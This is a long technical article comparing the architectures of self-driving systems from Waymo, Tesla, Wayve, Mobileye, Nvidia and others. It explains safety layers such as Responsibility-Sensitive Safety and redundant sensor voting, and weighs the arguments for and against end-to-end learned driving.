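Nissan plans to put Wayve's system in its Elgrand van in Japan in the year ending March 2028. Nissan's technology chief, Eiichi Akashi, called the system the most advanced available but said it was hard to see how it makes decisions.

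Most of Wayve's commercial deployments are still to come. In June 2026, Uber said it expected London's first robotaxis within months, and Wayve announced that its system would run in robotaxis from Stellantis, the maker of Jeep, on Uber's network. Mercedes-Benz is among Wayve's investors and strategic partners. When Reuters rode in one of the company's cars around San Francisco in 2026, Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, was in the driver's seat.

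### Mobileye

Mobileye connects separate learned models using engineered code. Its *Compound AI* (2025) describes one or more models each for sensing, planning and acting, which engineers develop and refine independently. Unlike at Waymo, an error in the plan therefore does not automatically lead to corrections in perception. Mobileye uses cameras, radar and lidar, along with a map that it builds from data collected by cars on the road. It writes some safety principles as formulas instead of having the models learn them.

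Mobileye trains planning mainly in simulation. In *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Schwiger, 2026), Mobileye's chief executive, Amnon Shashua, said that real recordings are enough to train perception, but that planning needs far more data because each action changes what other road users do. Mobileye therefore uses reinforcement learning with many simulated road users at once, on roads taken from its own maps. Shashua claimed that it could run a billion hours of training overnight. By comparison, Apple's researchers trained a planner in GIGAFLOW with about 83 million hours of practice.

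A simulator that fast almost certainly gives the planner positions and speeds rather than camera images, because generating images for a billion hours of driving would take far more computing. If so, Mobileye's planner also works from a readable description in the car, which fits the company's emphasis on defined interfaces. Mobileye has not confirmed this.

The planner has a fast and a slow layer. The fast one handles steering, braking and lane keeping dozens of times a second. The slow one interprets unusual scenes, such as a police officer blocking a lane, and changes the planner's priorities without giving commands of its own. It might make the car more willing to give way or stop it from overtaking. Because this layer has no immediate safety role, Shashua suggested it could run outside the car.

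Mobileye's products range from driver assistance to Chauffeur, which lets the driver look away from the road, and Drive, which needs no driver. *Compound AI* presents the architecture as the basis for all of them, but gives no mileage or cities for Chauffeur or Drive.

### Nvidia

Nvidia supplies chips, models and software to companies that build self-driving cars. Its Alpamayo models reason in words before planning a path. Alpamayo 2 Super, which Nvidia released in August, has 34 billion parameters, or adjustable values. 日経ビジネス電子版 Special's *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026) covers a presentation by Nvidia's Matt Cragun at an industry summit in Tokyo in September 2026.

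The 34-billion-parameter model is too large for a car, so Nvidia shrinks it by distillation, to about 2 billion parameters, and by quantisation, which stores each value with fewer digits. At two bytes each, 34 billion values need 68 gigabytes of memory, while 2 billion values at one byte each need 2 gigabytes.

Nvidia's design runs Alpamayo alongside a more conventional driving system, which the company calls the classical stack. Each produces a trajectory, and a separate arbitration layer chooses between them. The summit report does not say how much of the classical stack is learned.

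Nvidia presents the written reasoning as a way for the model to explain its decisions. For the earlier Alpamayo-1.5, however, *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* found that the path depended only partly on the written reasoning. The smaller model in the car may also reason differently from the 34-billion-parameter model, so tests of the larger one might not show what the car does.

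A car with Alpamayo may be supervised or driverless, depending on the company that builds it. At the same summit, the distributor Macnica discussed trials of Alpamayo in Japan. Nvidia also offers a simulator and a reinforcement-learning environment free for commercial use.

### Li Auto

The Chinese carmaker Li Auto is moving towards Tesla's reliance on cameras without giving up lidar. *对话理想汽车谢炎、詹锟* (胥, 2026) reports on a June 2026 briefing by Li Auto's technology chief, Xie Yan, and its foundation model lead, Zhan Kun. The model learns the three-dimensional structure of a scene mainly from camera images. Lidar remains as a fallback for extreme cases at Levels 3 and 4 and as a source of better training data.

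Li Auto aimed to match Tesla's FSD by the end of 2026. Some owners of its L9 Livis found the car slow to accelerate and too cautious in traffic, and Xie promised a more assertive version. The company has not published enough about its model's structure to show what the planner receives.

### Where the systems fall

The table places the other five in the scheme used earlier for research systems. Only Waymo's position follows directly from a published diagram.

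| Learned part of the chain | Planner receives only a readable description | Readable description exists, but planner also receives learned features | No readable description required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception and planning | Mobileye (inferred) | Waymo | Wayve (inferred), Nvidia's Alpamayo |
| Everything up to the steering command | – | – | Tesla |

Mobileye also mentions models for "acting", so it may belong in the lower row. Wayve would move one column to the left if its planner relies on the safety map. Tesla's place depends on Elluswamy's statement that the readable outputs are detachable. If its cars always produced those outputs and used them to choose a path, Tesla would belong in the middle column with Waymo.

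### Are the designs converging?

Lee argues that the designs of Waymo, Tesla and Wayve are more alike than the companies admit. Waymo trains its networks jointly, as its rivals do, though many people believe it still depends on hand-written rules. Lee claims that without the sensor fusion encoder, Waymo's model would be very similar to Tesla's and Wayve's. Lee also suspects that Tesla and Wayve play down the modular parts of their systems because investors like the idea of a radically simple approach.

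Much of what the companies said in 2026 supports this. Elluswamy's list of readable outputs covers most of what Waymo's encoder and decoder produce, including vehicles, lanes and forecasts. Tesla and Waymo both find written reasoning too slow to control a car, and both transfer the results of slower models to the network that drives. They also train simulators and use them for reinforcement learning. Waymo has moved from many specialised models to a few large ones. At the September summit, a PwC consultant described combinations of rules and end-to-end learning as the industry's mainstream approach.

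But removing the sensor fusion encoder would be a much bigger change than Lee suggests. Waymo describes it as the part that reads lidar and radar, while the vision-language model works from camera images. Without the encoder, the car would drive on cameras alone, an approach Tesla uses and Waymo rejects. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026) that the pure end-to-end systems the company had tried did not meet its safety standard at the scale it operates. He also said that visibility was far better with all three types of sensor. Waymo has a commercial interest in both claims, and Axios reports no test results for either.

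Waymo and Tesla also use their readable outputs differently. Waymo's system checks the trajectory against the objects and road layout it outputs, while Tesla's can control the car without using such a description. If either network missed a pedestrian, an engineer could find the error in its outputs afterwards, but only Waymo has described a component that uses those outputs to stop a bad plan while the car is driving.

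Lee's claim therefore holds for how the companies train their networks, but much less for what the cars sense and how they use readable outputs. It does not hold for Mobileye, which refines its components independently and fixes the interfaces between them. Lee predicted that, as Wayve moved towards commercial service, it would have to add information sources that are easier to test. The safety map could be an early sign of this, but Wayve's own driving engine produces it, so it may share the engine's mistakes.

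## Safety checks around a learned driver

Waymo, Nvidia and Mobileye all describe a separate component, called a safety layer, that checks the learned planner's output before the car acts on it. The safety layer can reject a trajectory or replace it with another. The protection it gives depends on where its information comes from and on what the car can do after a rejection.

### Four arrangements

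Safety layers take four main forms, and some cars combine several of them.

- A filter tests each proposed trajectory against a set of limits and rejects any that breaks one. It cannot drive, so the planner has to offer another trajectory.
- A backup is a simpler driving component, sometimes one that can only brake in its lane. A monitor gives it control when the main planner's output becomes unsafe.
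- An arbiter receives trajectories from two complete driving systems, either of which could drive the car alone, and picks one.
- An independent emergency brake ignores the plan. It has its own detection software, and sometimes its own sensor, and it brakes when a collision is close.

In the earlier example, a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead of a car travelling at 13.4 metres per second. Suppose the learned planner proposes keeping that speed. A filter rejects that plan and waits for one that brakes. A monitor switches to the backup, which stops the car. An arbiter can choose the other system's plan, which might slow the car and steer around the pedestrian. The emergency brake acts last. If it triggers one second before the collision and the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, the car still hits the pedestrian at about 20 kilometres per hour.

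### The Simplex pattern

The backup arrangement comes from control engineering, where it is called Simplex. Crenshaw (2008) traces it to a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". A Simplex system switches between a subsystem that performs well but is hard to verify and one that does less but offers high assurance. This gives it the features of the first and the safety of the second.

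Sorting a list is a simple example. A programmer may have a fast sorting program that nobody has proved correct and a slow one that has been proved correct. The computer runs the fast program and checks that the result is in order and that no items are missing. If the check fails, it runs the slow program. The final list is always right, even if the fast program has many errors.

Driving is harder to safeguard than sorting a list. A simple check can catch every error in a sorted list, but whether a car's planned trajectory is safe depends on what other people do next. If the list fails its check, there is also time to run a slower sorting program, whereas a car keeps moving while it switches to its backup.

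*Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes a pattern for cars that uses two controllers. The capable controller is the ordinary self-driving software, and the baseline controller carries out one fixed response, such as braking. A decision module tests a condition, which must guarantee that the fixed response will still keep the car safe. If the condition fails, the module switches to the baseline controller. It switches back only when the condition holds with a margin, so that the car doesn't alternate rapidly between the two controllers.

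The car therefore has to switch to the backup while there is still room to stop. If the car is travelling at 13.4 metres per second and the backup needs 0.2 seconds to take effect, a backup that brakes at 7 metres per second squared must start at least 15.5 metres from the pedestrian. One that brakes at 4 metres per second squared must start at least 25.1 metres away. The gentler backup is more comfortable, but it also intervenes more often when the planner was about to slow down anyway.

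### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of such conditions and responses. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, start from the fact that no car can rule out every crash. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, with others on all sides, cannot stop them from hitting it. They aim instead for a car that never causes a crash and that allows for reasonable mistakes by others. In law, this is the duty of care, and they turn it into formulas that express five rules:

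1. Do not hit the car in front.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Treat right of way as something that others give, and do not take it.
4. Take care where visibility is limited.
5. Avoid a crash whenever that is possible without causing another.

The first rule gives a minimum following distance. It assumes that the car in front brakes as hard as it reasonably could, while the car behind speeds up until it responds and then brakes only moderately:

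*d* = *v*₁*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*₁ + *aρ*)² / 2*b* − *v*₂² / 2*B*

Here *v*₁ is the speed of the car behind and *v*₂ the speed of the car in front. During the response time *ρ*, the car behind accelerates by at most *a*, and then it brakes at *b* or harder. The car in front brakes at no more than *B*. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

Take two cars that are both travelling at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour), with *ρ* = 0.5, *a* = 2, *b* = 4 and *B* = 8:

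- During the response time, the car behind covers 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 10.25 metres and reaches 21 metres per second.
- It then needs 21² / (2 × 4) = 55.1 metres to stop.
- The car in front stops in 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres.
- The minimum distance is 10.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 metres, or about two seconds of driving.

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption changed | Minimum distance |
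|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m |
| Response time of 1.5 s instead of 0.5 s | 73.4 m |
| Own braking of 7 m/s² instead of 4 | 16.8 m |
| Car in front brakes at 6 m/s² at most | 32.0 m |
| Car in front can stop instantly | 65.4 m |

When the gap falls below the minimum distance, the car must make a "proper response". It may accelerate by up to *a* during the response time, and then it must brake at *b* or harder until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. If it is standing still, it must not move off. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that does this never hits the one in front, as long as the assumptions hold. Before any collision, the gap must shrink to the minimum distance. Each time it does, there is just enough room for the response, so the car either regains a safe gap or stops in time.

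The car can apply the rule separately to every other road user and then obey the strictest limit on its acceleration. This works because the limits never conflict. If the rule also made a car speed up when someone approached fast from behind, that car might have to accelerate and brake at the same time, and the software would have to consider all road users together.

RSS also assumes a fixed worst case instead of predicting what other drivers will do, because Mobileye considers forecasting human behaviour too unwieldy for a guarantee. The formula needs only a limit on how hard the driver in front might brake, not a forecast of whether they will. According to a Mobileye fact sheet, RSS is independent of the planner and rejects actions that could lead to danger, so engineers can use it to check a neural network as easily as hand-written rules.

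The guarantee holds only if the driver in front brakes no harder than *B*. A very high *B* covers more drivers but makes the car extremely defensive, and with an unlimited *B* the car must treat every car ahead as stationary. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set the values. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) describes the method as dividing safety into concrete conditions that a computer can check. The computer still needs correct measurements to check them.

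The RSS settings also have to suit the planner. With its earlier settings and a desired speed of 30 metres per second, the Intelligent Driver Model follows a car at 20 metres per second with a gap of about 36 metres. This is less than the 40.4 metres RSS requires, so RSS would brake a car that was driving as its designers intended.

### A fallback in simulation

*SafetyNet* (2021) measured the effect of putting a rule-based fallback around a learned planner. In simulation, the fallback cut collisions by 95%, close calls by 40% and uncomfortable braking by 92%, but it also made the car more conservative, which increased passive driving by 29.5%.

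The rules rejected the learned trajectory mainly for geometric or physical reasons: it left the drivable surface, touched a parked object or another road user's forecast position, left an unworkable gap, or needed a change of steering that the car could not make. The rules also had weaknesses. In one case, an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed while the car was close to the dividing line, which exposed a fault in the system's implementation.

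### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo calls its onboard validation layer both "AI-based" and a "hard backstop", and the two descriptions are hard to reconcile. An engineer can say exactly when a fixed limit will reject a plan, but it is much harder to predict how a neural network will respond to an unfamiliar scene.

Waymo says the layer applies limits from physics and traffic law with the help of techniques like reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI. Most plausibly, people wrote the limits, and learned components supply many of the quantities that the layer compares with them. If so, how "hard" the backstop is would vary between checks.

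A plan that takes a curve with a radius of 20 metres at 13.4 metres per second requires a sideways acceleration of *v*²/*r* = 9.0 metres per second squared, more than the roughly 7 that a dry road allows. The safety layer needs only the plan and the formula to detect this, so it can reject the plan every time. A check on following distance needs the position and speed of the car in front, which neural networks help to measure. A check on whether the car will hit a pedestrian who is still on the pavement also needs a forecast of the pedestrian's movement. Even if the final comparison is equally strict in all three checks, a wrong estimate can let a bad plan through in the last two.

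Waymo's account of its foundation model suggests that the validation layer gets its estimates from that model. According to Waymo, the model's World Decoder generates the car's trajectories and also produces "signals for trajectory validation". If the layer relies on these signals, and on the objects and road layout that the model outputs, it is separate code but uses the same description of the scene as the learned driver. Waymo's cars have the sensors to build a second description, but the company has not said whether the layer does so, or whether the car tries another plan, slows down or stops after the layer rejects a trajectory.

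### Nvidia's arbitration layer

Nvidia describes its classical stack as "safety-certified" perception and planning, so it does not depend on Alpamayo to find objects around the car. The arbitration layer evaluates trajectories from both systems in real time, according to 日経ビジネス電子版 Special.

Nvidia has not published the layer's criteria for choosing between plans, which strongly affect how the car drives. Suppose Alpamayo's plan is to drive over a plastic bag, while the classical stack has classed the bag as an obstacle and its plan is to brake. If the arbiter always picks the more cautious plan, the car brakes, and it ends up driving much like the classical stack alone. To choose correctly, the arbiter needs a way to determine whether the object is a bag, and the two systems already differ on that.

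Nvidia says its Halos safety software surrounds the AI models with rule-based functions that behave predictably, including automatic emergency braking. Another layer isolates safety-critical functions so that faults elsewhere cannot reach the vehicle's controls. The company's collision avoidance can also steer around a hazard. The combination first reaches customers in the Mercedes-Benz CLA at Level 2, where a human driver is the last check. For robotaxis, Nvidia's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* describes pairing Alpamayo with "independent safety checks".

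### Mobileye's primary, guardian and fallback

Mobileye's design starts from majority voting, in which the car follows any two of three sensors that agree. This works for deciding whether to brake, but not for locating the lane, because three systems can give three different answers. Mobileye therefore gives the systems different jobs. The primary proposes a lane or a trajectory, and the guardian checks whether the proposal is valid without offering an alternative. If the guardian rejects it, the car follows the fallback, a second system that can also drive.

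The result is wrong only if at least two of the three systems fail together:

- If the primary and the guardian fail, a bad plan passes.
- If the primary and the fallback fail, the guardian replaces one bad plan with another.
- If the guardian and the fallback fail, a bad plan replaces a good one.

If each system fails with probability *ε*, and the failures are independent, then

probability of a wrong result = 3*ε*² − 2*ε*³

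This is exactly the figure for a majority vote among three. Mobileye's presentation *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, by Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz, states the same property as a theorem, with an error of order *ε*². They use one failure in 1,000 hours as an example of a small *ε*, for which the formula gives about three failures in a million hours.

Engineers have to make the redundant systems independent of one another. In Mobileye's braking example, the camera is the primary system, the radar is the guardian and the lidar is the fallback. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* criticises cars in which each sensor detects only some of the surroundings and software combines the results into a single picture. Mobileye instead uses one channel for cameras and another for radar and lidar, and each builds a complete picture. Its network also has an extra end-to-end output that gives control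 commands directly. Mobileye treats this output as a redundant component and accepts that it may fail relatively often.

In BMW's Personal Pilot L3, a Level 3 system, a "comfort channel" that combines data from all the sensors normally drives the car, according to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025). Each sensor channel also calculates its own safety limit. If the car breaks two or more of these limits, it switches to a safe fallback trajectory.

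### comma.ai's safety processor

Comma.ai makes openpilot, open-source driver-assistance software that steers with a neural network and controls speed in ordinary cars. Its safety layer is unusually small. All control messages must pass through a separate processor called the panda, which sits between openpilot and the car's internal network. As *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* explains, the panda keeps a variable that records whether openpilot may control the car. Turning on cruise control sets this variable, and pressing the brake pedal always clears it. The panda also limits how sharply openpilot can act.

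comma.ai's *Safety* page states the sideways limit as 0.9 seconds of maximum steering to move the car one metre. This corresponds to a constant sideways acceleration of about 2.5 metres per second squared. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane would reach the line in about 0.8 seconds. A typical driver reacts in 0.6 to 0.7 seconds, so the limit gives an attentive driver just enough time and a distracted one too little. openpilot therefore also monitors the driver.

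None of this depends on the neural network, so developers can replace the network without weakening the panda's guarantee. But the guarantee covers only actions the software takes. If openpilot fails to brake for a stopped lorry, the panda does not intervene, because openpilot has sent no forbidden message for it to block.

| System | What the check examines | What happens if the check fails | Separate view of the road |
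|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Every proposed trajectory | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Nvidia | Trajectories from two stacks | Car follows the other stack | Yes, in the classical stack |
| Mobileye | The primary system's proposal | Car follows the fallback system | Yes, from different sensors |
| BMW Personal Pilot L3 | The car's state, against a limit from each sensor channel | Car follows a fallback trajectory | Yes, one per sensor channel |
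| comma.ai | Commands to the car | Panda blocks the command and the driver carries on | None |

### Shared blind spots

RSS calculates distances only to the road users that perception has found. If perception misses a pedestrian, a plan that would hit them can pass the check. For this reason, *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) calls for an analysis of how independent the sensor is from the guard that monitors it, to prevent a "common cause failure" in which one fault disables both. It accepts that a guard may itself contain machine learning.

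Even a small overlap in the failures of redundant systems makes wrong results much more common. In Mobileye's example, three independent systems that each fail once in 1,000 hours together give a wrong result about once in 330,000 hours. If 5% of each system's failures also affect the other two, they give a wrong result about once in 19,000 hours, and nearly all of those failures are shared. Making each system more reliable then helps much less than making them fail for different reasons.

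Using different sensors removes some shared causes of failure, such as glare, which affects cameras but not radar. But two networks trained on the same recordings may still both be poor at recognising a person lying in the road, and two systems that use the same map will share its errors. Adding another channel helps if it is different enough. *The Safety Shell* (2023) tested a design that chooses among several driving channels, including in simulations where the first two both had faults. A third channel clearly helped the car to keep operating, even though it was limited.

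### Rules that are hard to write

Engineers can count perception errors because people will agree on whether there is a car in front, but people may disagree on whether a self-driving car should give way at a junction. In the account of its safety methodology, Mobileye uses this contrast to argue that a safer driving decision is not always a better one. For example, the safest speed on a residential street with parked cars on both sides is extremely low, because a child could run out at any point.

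With a delay of 0.5 seconds and hard braking, a car can stop for a child who appears 5 metres ahead only if it is travelling below about 20 kilometres per hour, or about 14 if the child appears 3 metres ahead. Few people drive that slowly past every parked car, so a useful check must accept some risk, and physics does not determine how much. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) makes the same point about RSS, arguing that the line between the assertive driving it permits and the aggressive driving it forbids depends on what a particular society accepts.

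Checking a learned driver against traffic law is difficult because drivers sometimes have to break one rule to follow a more important one, for instance by crossing a solid line to pass a broken-down lorry. A filter that enforces every rule strictly would leave the car stuck behind the lorry. A filter that allows exceptions has to recognise when each one applies, which requires the judgement its designers wanted to keep out of it. Software can also fail to follow a clear rule. Waymo had to recall its software because its cars could drive past stopped school buses, which the law clearly forbids.

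### Needless braking

A safety layer checks the car's plans so often that even rare errors add up. At ten checks a second, it makes 36,000 an hour. If one check in a million wrongly rejects a safe plan, the layer intervenes needlessly about once every 28 hours of driving. Waymo's fleet covers 3.9 million driverless miles a week. At an average of 20 miles per hour, a layer with this error rate would intervene needlessly in the fleet's cars about 7,000 times a week.

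Some unnecessary emergency stops would be dangerous. Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second brakes at 8 metres per second squared for no reason, and a car 25 metres behind it, travelling at the same speed, can brake at 7. If the driver behind reacts in 0.7 seconds, they need a gap of 17.6 metres, so they stop in time. If they react in 1.5 seconds, they need 33.6 metres, so they hit the car in front. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* treats unwarranted emergency stops as a hazard with its own safety requirement.

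Making the check more sensitive makes this problem worse. In Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”*, Shashua argued that if any one of three sensors can trigger braking, needless braking roughly triples. If each sensor gives a false alarm in one case in 1,000 and misses a hazard equally often, and the errors are independent, the choice of rule has these effects:

| Sensors that must agree before the car brakes | False alarms | Missed hazards |
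|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 3 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion |
| Two of three | 3 in a million | 3 in a million |
| All three | 1 in a billion | 3 in 1,000 |

Two-out-of-three voting reduces both kinds of error, which is why BMW and Mobileye use versions of it. It helps with measurement errors, but not with a rule that is too cautious. In the tests in *The Safety Shell*, an RSS check braked at 8 metres per second squared. A design that arbitrated between three channels needed to brake that hard in only one test, at speeds above 10 metres per second.

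### When stopping is unsafe

The driver is still in charge in a Level 2 system such as openpilot, so comma.ai can say that doing nothing is always a safe option. But if the safety layer of a driverless car rejects every plan, the car still has to act, and it usually brakes.

A stationary car can be a serious hazard. On a motorway, a driver travelling at 30 metres per second who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs about 109 metres to stop. If a bend hides the stopped car until it is 80 metres away, the driver hits it at about 73 kilometres per hour. Stopping on a railway crossing or in front of a fire engine is also worse than carrying on. At Level 3, the car can ask the driver to take over. A car without a driver has to get itself to a safe place.

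Braking can also leave the car stuck. In *The Safety Shell*, the RSS check could not keep the car operating in any test where an object stayed in front of it. But when another vehicle merged ahead, the paper's own design used its fallback to brake until there was enough distance, then gave control back to the main system.

To reach the hard shoulder, the backup has to find a gap in the next lane, predict whether the driver there will let the car in, and recognise a safe place to stop. It therefore needs most of the perception, prediction and planning that the main system has, which makes it much harder to verify than a backup that only brakes. Mobileye's and Nvidia's designs use a second complete driving system as the backup, so any proof that the whole car is safe has to cover that system's reliability too.

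## The arguments for and against letting learned models drive

Tesla's network can drive without producing a readable description of the road, while Waymo and Mobileye put a separate check between the learned planner and the car. Engineers at all three companies have published their reasons, which concern three decisions: whether to train the components together, how many readable interfaces to keep in the car, and which parts to write by hand. People often defend all three decisions at once, although a good reason for one may be irrelevant to the others. Numbering each argument's premises makes this easier to see, because most objections affect a single step.

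### Interfaces lose information

Tesla's case begins with the links between modules. Elluswamy (2025), in *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future*, called the one between perception and planning "very ill-defined" and liable to lose critical information. The argument runs:

1. Separate modules have to pass a description of the surroundings in a fixed form.
2. That description leaves out things the planner sometimes needs, including how uncertain the measurements are.
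3. No planner can recover what the description left out.
4. Training the whole system on its driving errors teaches the early parts what the later parts need.
5. Therefore a single network can drive better than a chain of modules.

In a February 2026 talk, Elluswamy illustrated premise 2 with birds. One recording showed a Tesla waiting for a group of chickens to cross, including a straggler. In another, a car with nobody inside backed up and drove around some geese standing in the road. The movement of the birds' legs shows which ones mean to cross, and Elluswamy doubted that anyone would build a chicken-leg detector to pass that information on.

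Information about uncertainty is lost more often. Suppose hitting a person is 10,000 times as bad as braking for nothing. The car should then brake whenever the chance that a shape is a person exceeds about 1 in 10,000. If a lorry is close behind, needless braking might be 100 times worse, which raises the threshold to about 1 in 100. The planner therefore needs the probability as well as the traffic conditions to decide whether to brake. A detector that drops everything below 50% can discard a possible person for whom the car should brake.

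Engineers can repair this particular loss by adding the probability to the list. Waymo goes further and passes learned embeddings between its components as a "rich interface", alongside the readable objects. Premise 2 is therefore an argument against a planner that receives only fixed fields, but not against having components or also producing a readable description.

Joint training also does not guarantee that the planner gets the information it needs. According to *MOJITO* (2026), most end-to-end systems still compress the sensor data into a small map of features and pass that map to a separate planner, which cannot go back to the images for missing details.

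Discarding some information can even improve driving. *Perception Modules Meet End-to-End Driving* (Zhang, Parkhimchyk and colleagues, 2026) tested six planners that drive from learned image features. Separate software, used only during training, labelled each patch of the image, and the network learned to remove the parts of its features that responded mainly to sky, vegetation and buildings. All six planners scored higher in simulation, by 0.31 to 1.01 points. A second technique used detected objects, the route and the car's future path to teach the network which scenes call for similar driving, and it raised the score of a leading planner, DrivoR, from 46.3 to 47.7. These gains are small, but they suggest that the networks had been using background details that made their driving worse.

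Premise 4 also has problems, because driving errors are a useful signal for perception, but adjusting everything together from the start may not be the best way to train. *Limits of End-to-End Learning* (Glasmachers, 2017) showed with simple experiments that training a modular network all at once can be inefficient and can fail completely. *Unified Prediction and Planning via Conflict-Aware Disjoint Parameter Training* (2026) examined a planner called HiP-AD, in which the goals of perception and planning can pull shared parameters in different directions. Training separate parameters for each group of goals and then merging them into one model improved its driving in both open and closed loop. *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026) notes, from earlier work on a system called ParaDrive, that some outputs from earlier stages matter much less to the plan than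 others.

Elluswamy also argues that a single network takes a predictable time to run, whereas code with many branches does not. Apollo's planner took up to 1.8 times as long in difficult traffic, which supports this. But a chain of several networks can be just as predictable, and a network with a predictable run time can still be too slow.

### Some judgements are hard to write as rules

Elluswamy's best-known example is a large puddle on a two-way road. Tesla's software steered into the empty oncoming lane to avoid it. Teslarati quotes Elluswamy's description of such choices as "mini-trolley problems", after the thought experiment in which every option does some harm. The argument is:

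1. Driving constantly requires trade-offs between unlike things, such as a puddle and the risk of meeting another car.
2. The right trade-off depends on so many details of the scene that engineers cannot write it down.
3. People make these trade-offs well, and recordings of their driving show how.
4. A network trained on the recordings learns to make the same trade-offs.
5. Therefore a learned planner will handle them better than a hand-written one.

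A hand-written planner gives each option a penalty and picks the option with the lowest. Suppose a car can either drive through a puddle or cross into the oncoming lane to avoid it. If the penalty is 3 for the puddle and 10 for the lane, the car always drives through the puddle. If the penalty for the lane is 2, the car always crosses, even before a blind bend. Neither setting is right, because the penalty for crossing should depend on what the car can see.

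An engineer can write that judgement as a rule too. Suppose passing the puddle means driving 40 metres in the other lane at 10 metres per second, which takes 4 seconds. An oncoming car at 15 metres per second covers 60 metres in that time, so the two cars together cover 100 metres. The rule could set the lane cost at 2 if the car can see at least 100 metres of empty road and make it prohibitive otherwise. This handles the puddle as Elluswamy described it, so the example does not show that the judgement is impossible to write down.

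The difficulty comes with the next scene, where a hedge may hide a driveway within those 100 metres or a cyclist may be riding near the edge of the far lane. Each case needs another condition and a reliable measurement for it. Nebot and Berrio Perez consider the range of driving situations effectively unbounded, and say that engineers can spend years adding rules for rare cases that people handle intuitively. Premise 2 is therefore a claim about how many exceptions there are and how quickly new ones appear, which a single example cannot establish.

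Premise 3 is weaker than it looks because what people do differs from what they value. Many drivers roll through stop signs, and Tesla had to remove recordings of this from its training data. Somebody had to decide which recordings to remove, so a person's judgement about good driving was still written in, through the data instead of the car's code. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz think that mistakes in such judgements may be harder to find in data preparation than in ordinary code. Nebot and Berrio Perez add that people react inconsistently in unusual situations, which are the ones that rules don't cover.

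Their remedy is to follow imitation with reinforcement learning, but engineers still have to write the reward. This improves on writing rules, because it is easier to penalise a collision than to prescribe the right action in every scene. But engineers still have to decide how heavily to penalise a splash from the puddle compared with a few seconds in the wrong lane.

Even with good recordings, a network could learn the wrong reason for a driver's swerve, an error called causal confusion. It might steer round any dark, shiny patch, including a sheet of black plastic, or cross into the oncoming lane whether or not it can see far enough ahead. Engineers could check for the second error by editing the recorded scene so that a hedge hides the oncoming lane. A planner that had learned to weigh avoiding the patch against the risk of meeting traffic would stay on its own side.

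### General methods overtake hand-built knowledge

Elluswamy also says that Tesla is on the right side of the "bitter lesson". The phrase comes from the computer scientist Rich Sutton, an authority on reinforcement learning. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argued from the history of AI that building in human knowledge helps in the short term, then reaches a plateau and can even hold back progress. Methods that make use of more computing eventually win. Sutton did not discuss driving, so the argument needs extra steps:

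1. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, general methods that use a lot of computing overtook methods built on human knowledge.
2. They did so because computing kept getting cheaper.
3. Driving resembles those fields in the ways that matter.
4. Rules and object lists are built-in human knowledge, and a single network trained on fleet data is the general method.
5. Therefore single networks will overtake structured systems.

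As evidence that scale already works in driving, Elluswamy showed a clip of a Tesla on a motorway behind a car that had begun to spin. The Tesla started braking at about 4 metres per second squared before the other car hit the barrier and bounced back. A forecast that assumed constant velocity would have shown the spinning car leaving the lane. The clip is impressive, but Tesla chose it, so it doesn't show how often the network brakes early for the wrong reason.

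Driving differs from chess and Go in at least two ways that affect premise 3. A program can play millions of games in an exact copy of chess, while traffic simulators only approximate traffic. Driving mistakes can also hurt people, unlike mistakes in a game. Srikanth Thirumalai of Waymo told Axios that even the best models "still hallucinate", and that a car has no refresh button. Cars also have limited computing power, although distillation eases this.

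Premise 4 is partly wrong about Sutton's argument. Sutton names two methods that scale, search and learning, and notes that learning played no big role in the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Hybrid A* and similar planners search through thousands of possible paths, so they use search, though with cost functions that people wrote. A network that goes directly from images to a steering command uses only learning.

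By contrast, Sutton's essay supports Tesla's case against object lists. Sutton warns against building in simple ideas about space and objects, and a list of boxes does that. Apple's GIGAFLOW and Tesla each follow half of his advice. GIGAFLOW comes closest to his ideal of agents that make their own discoveries, because it trained without human recordings, but its inputs were positions and speeds that engineers had chosen. Tesla starts from camera pixels but trains largely on human driving.

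Waymo accepts much of Sutton's lesson. It now describes its early collection of specialised models as "modular spaghetti" that no one could maintain at scale, and prefers a few large models in which data, "rather than brittle human priors", determines what matters. It still keeps an HD map and a validation layer. A company that has to put safe cars on the road this year can believe the lesson and keep its rules, because the lesson is about the long run and comes without a timetable. In Sutton's account, the same pattern appeared in Go about 20 years after chess.

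### A proof that structure saves data

The best-known theoretical argument for structure comes from Mobileye. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016), in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, compared a single network with a system of parts that each have a clear meaning. Their argument has these steps:

1. If engineers can test only the whole system, showing that it fails at most once in *N* cases takes roughly *N* cases.
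2. In a system with meaningful parts, a serious failure requires several events to happen together.
3. Those events are nearly independent.
4. Measuring how often each event happens takes far fewer cases.
5. When all the parts work, the car almost never fails.
6. Therefore the single network can need exponentially more examples.

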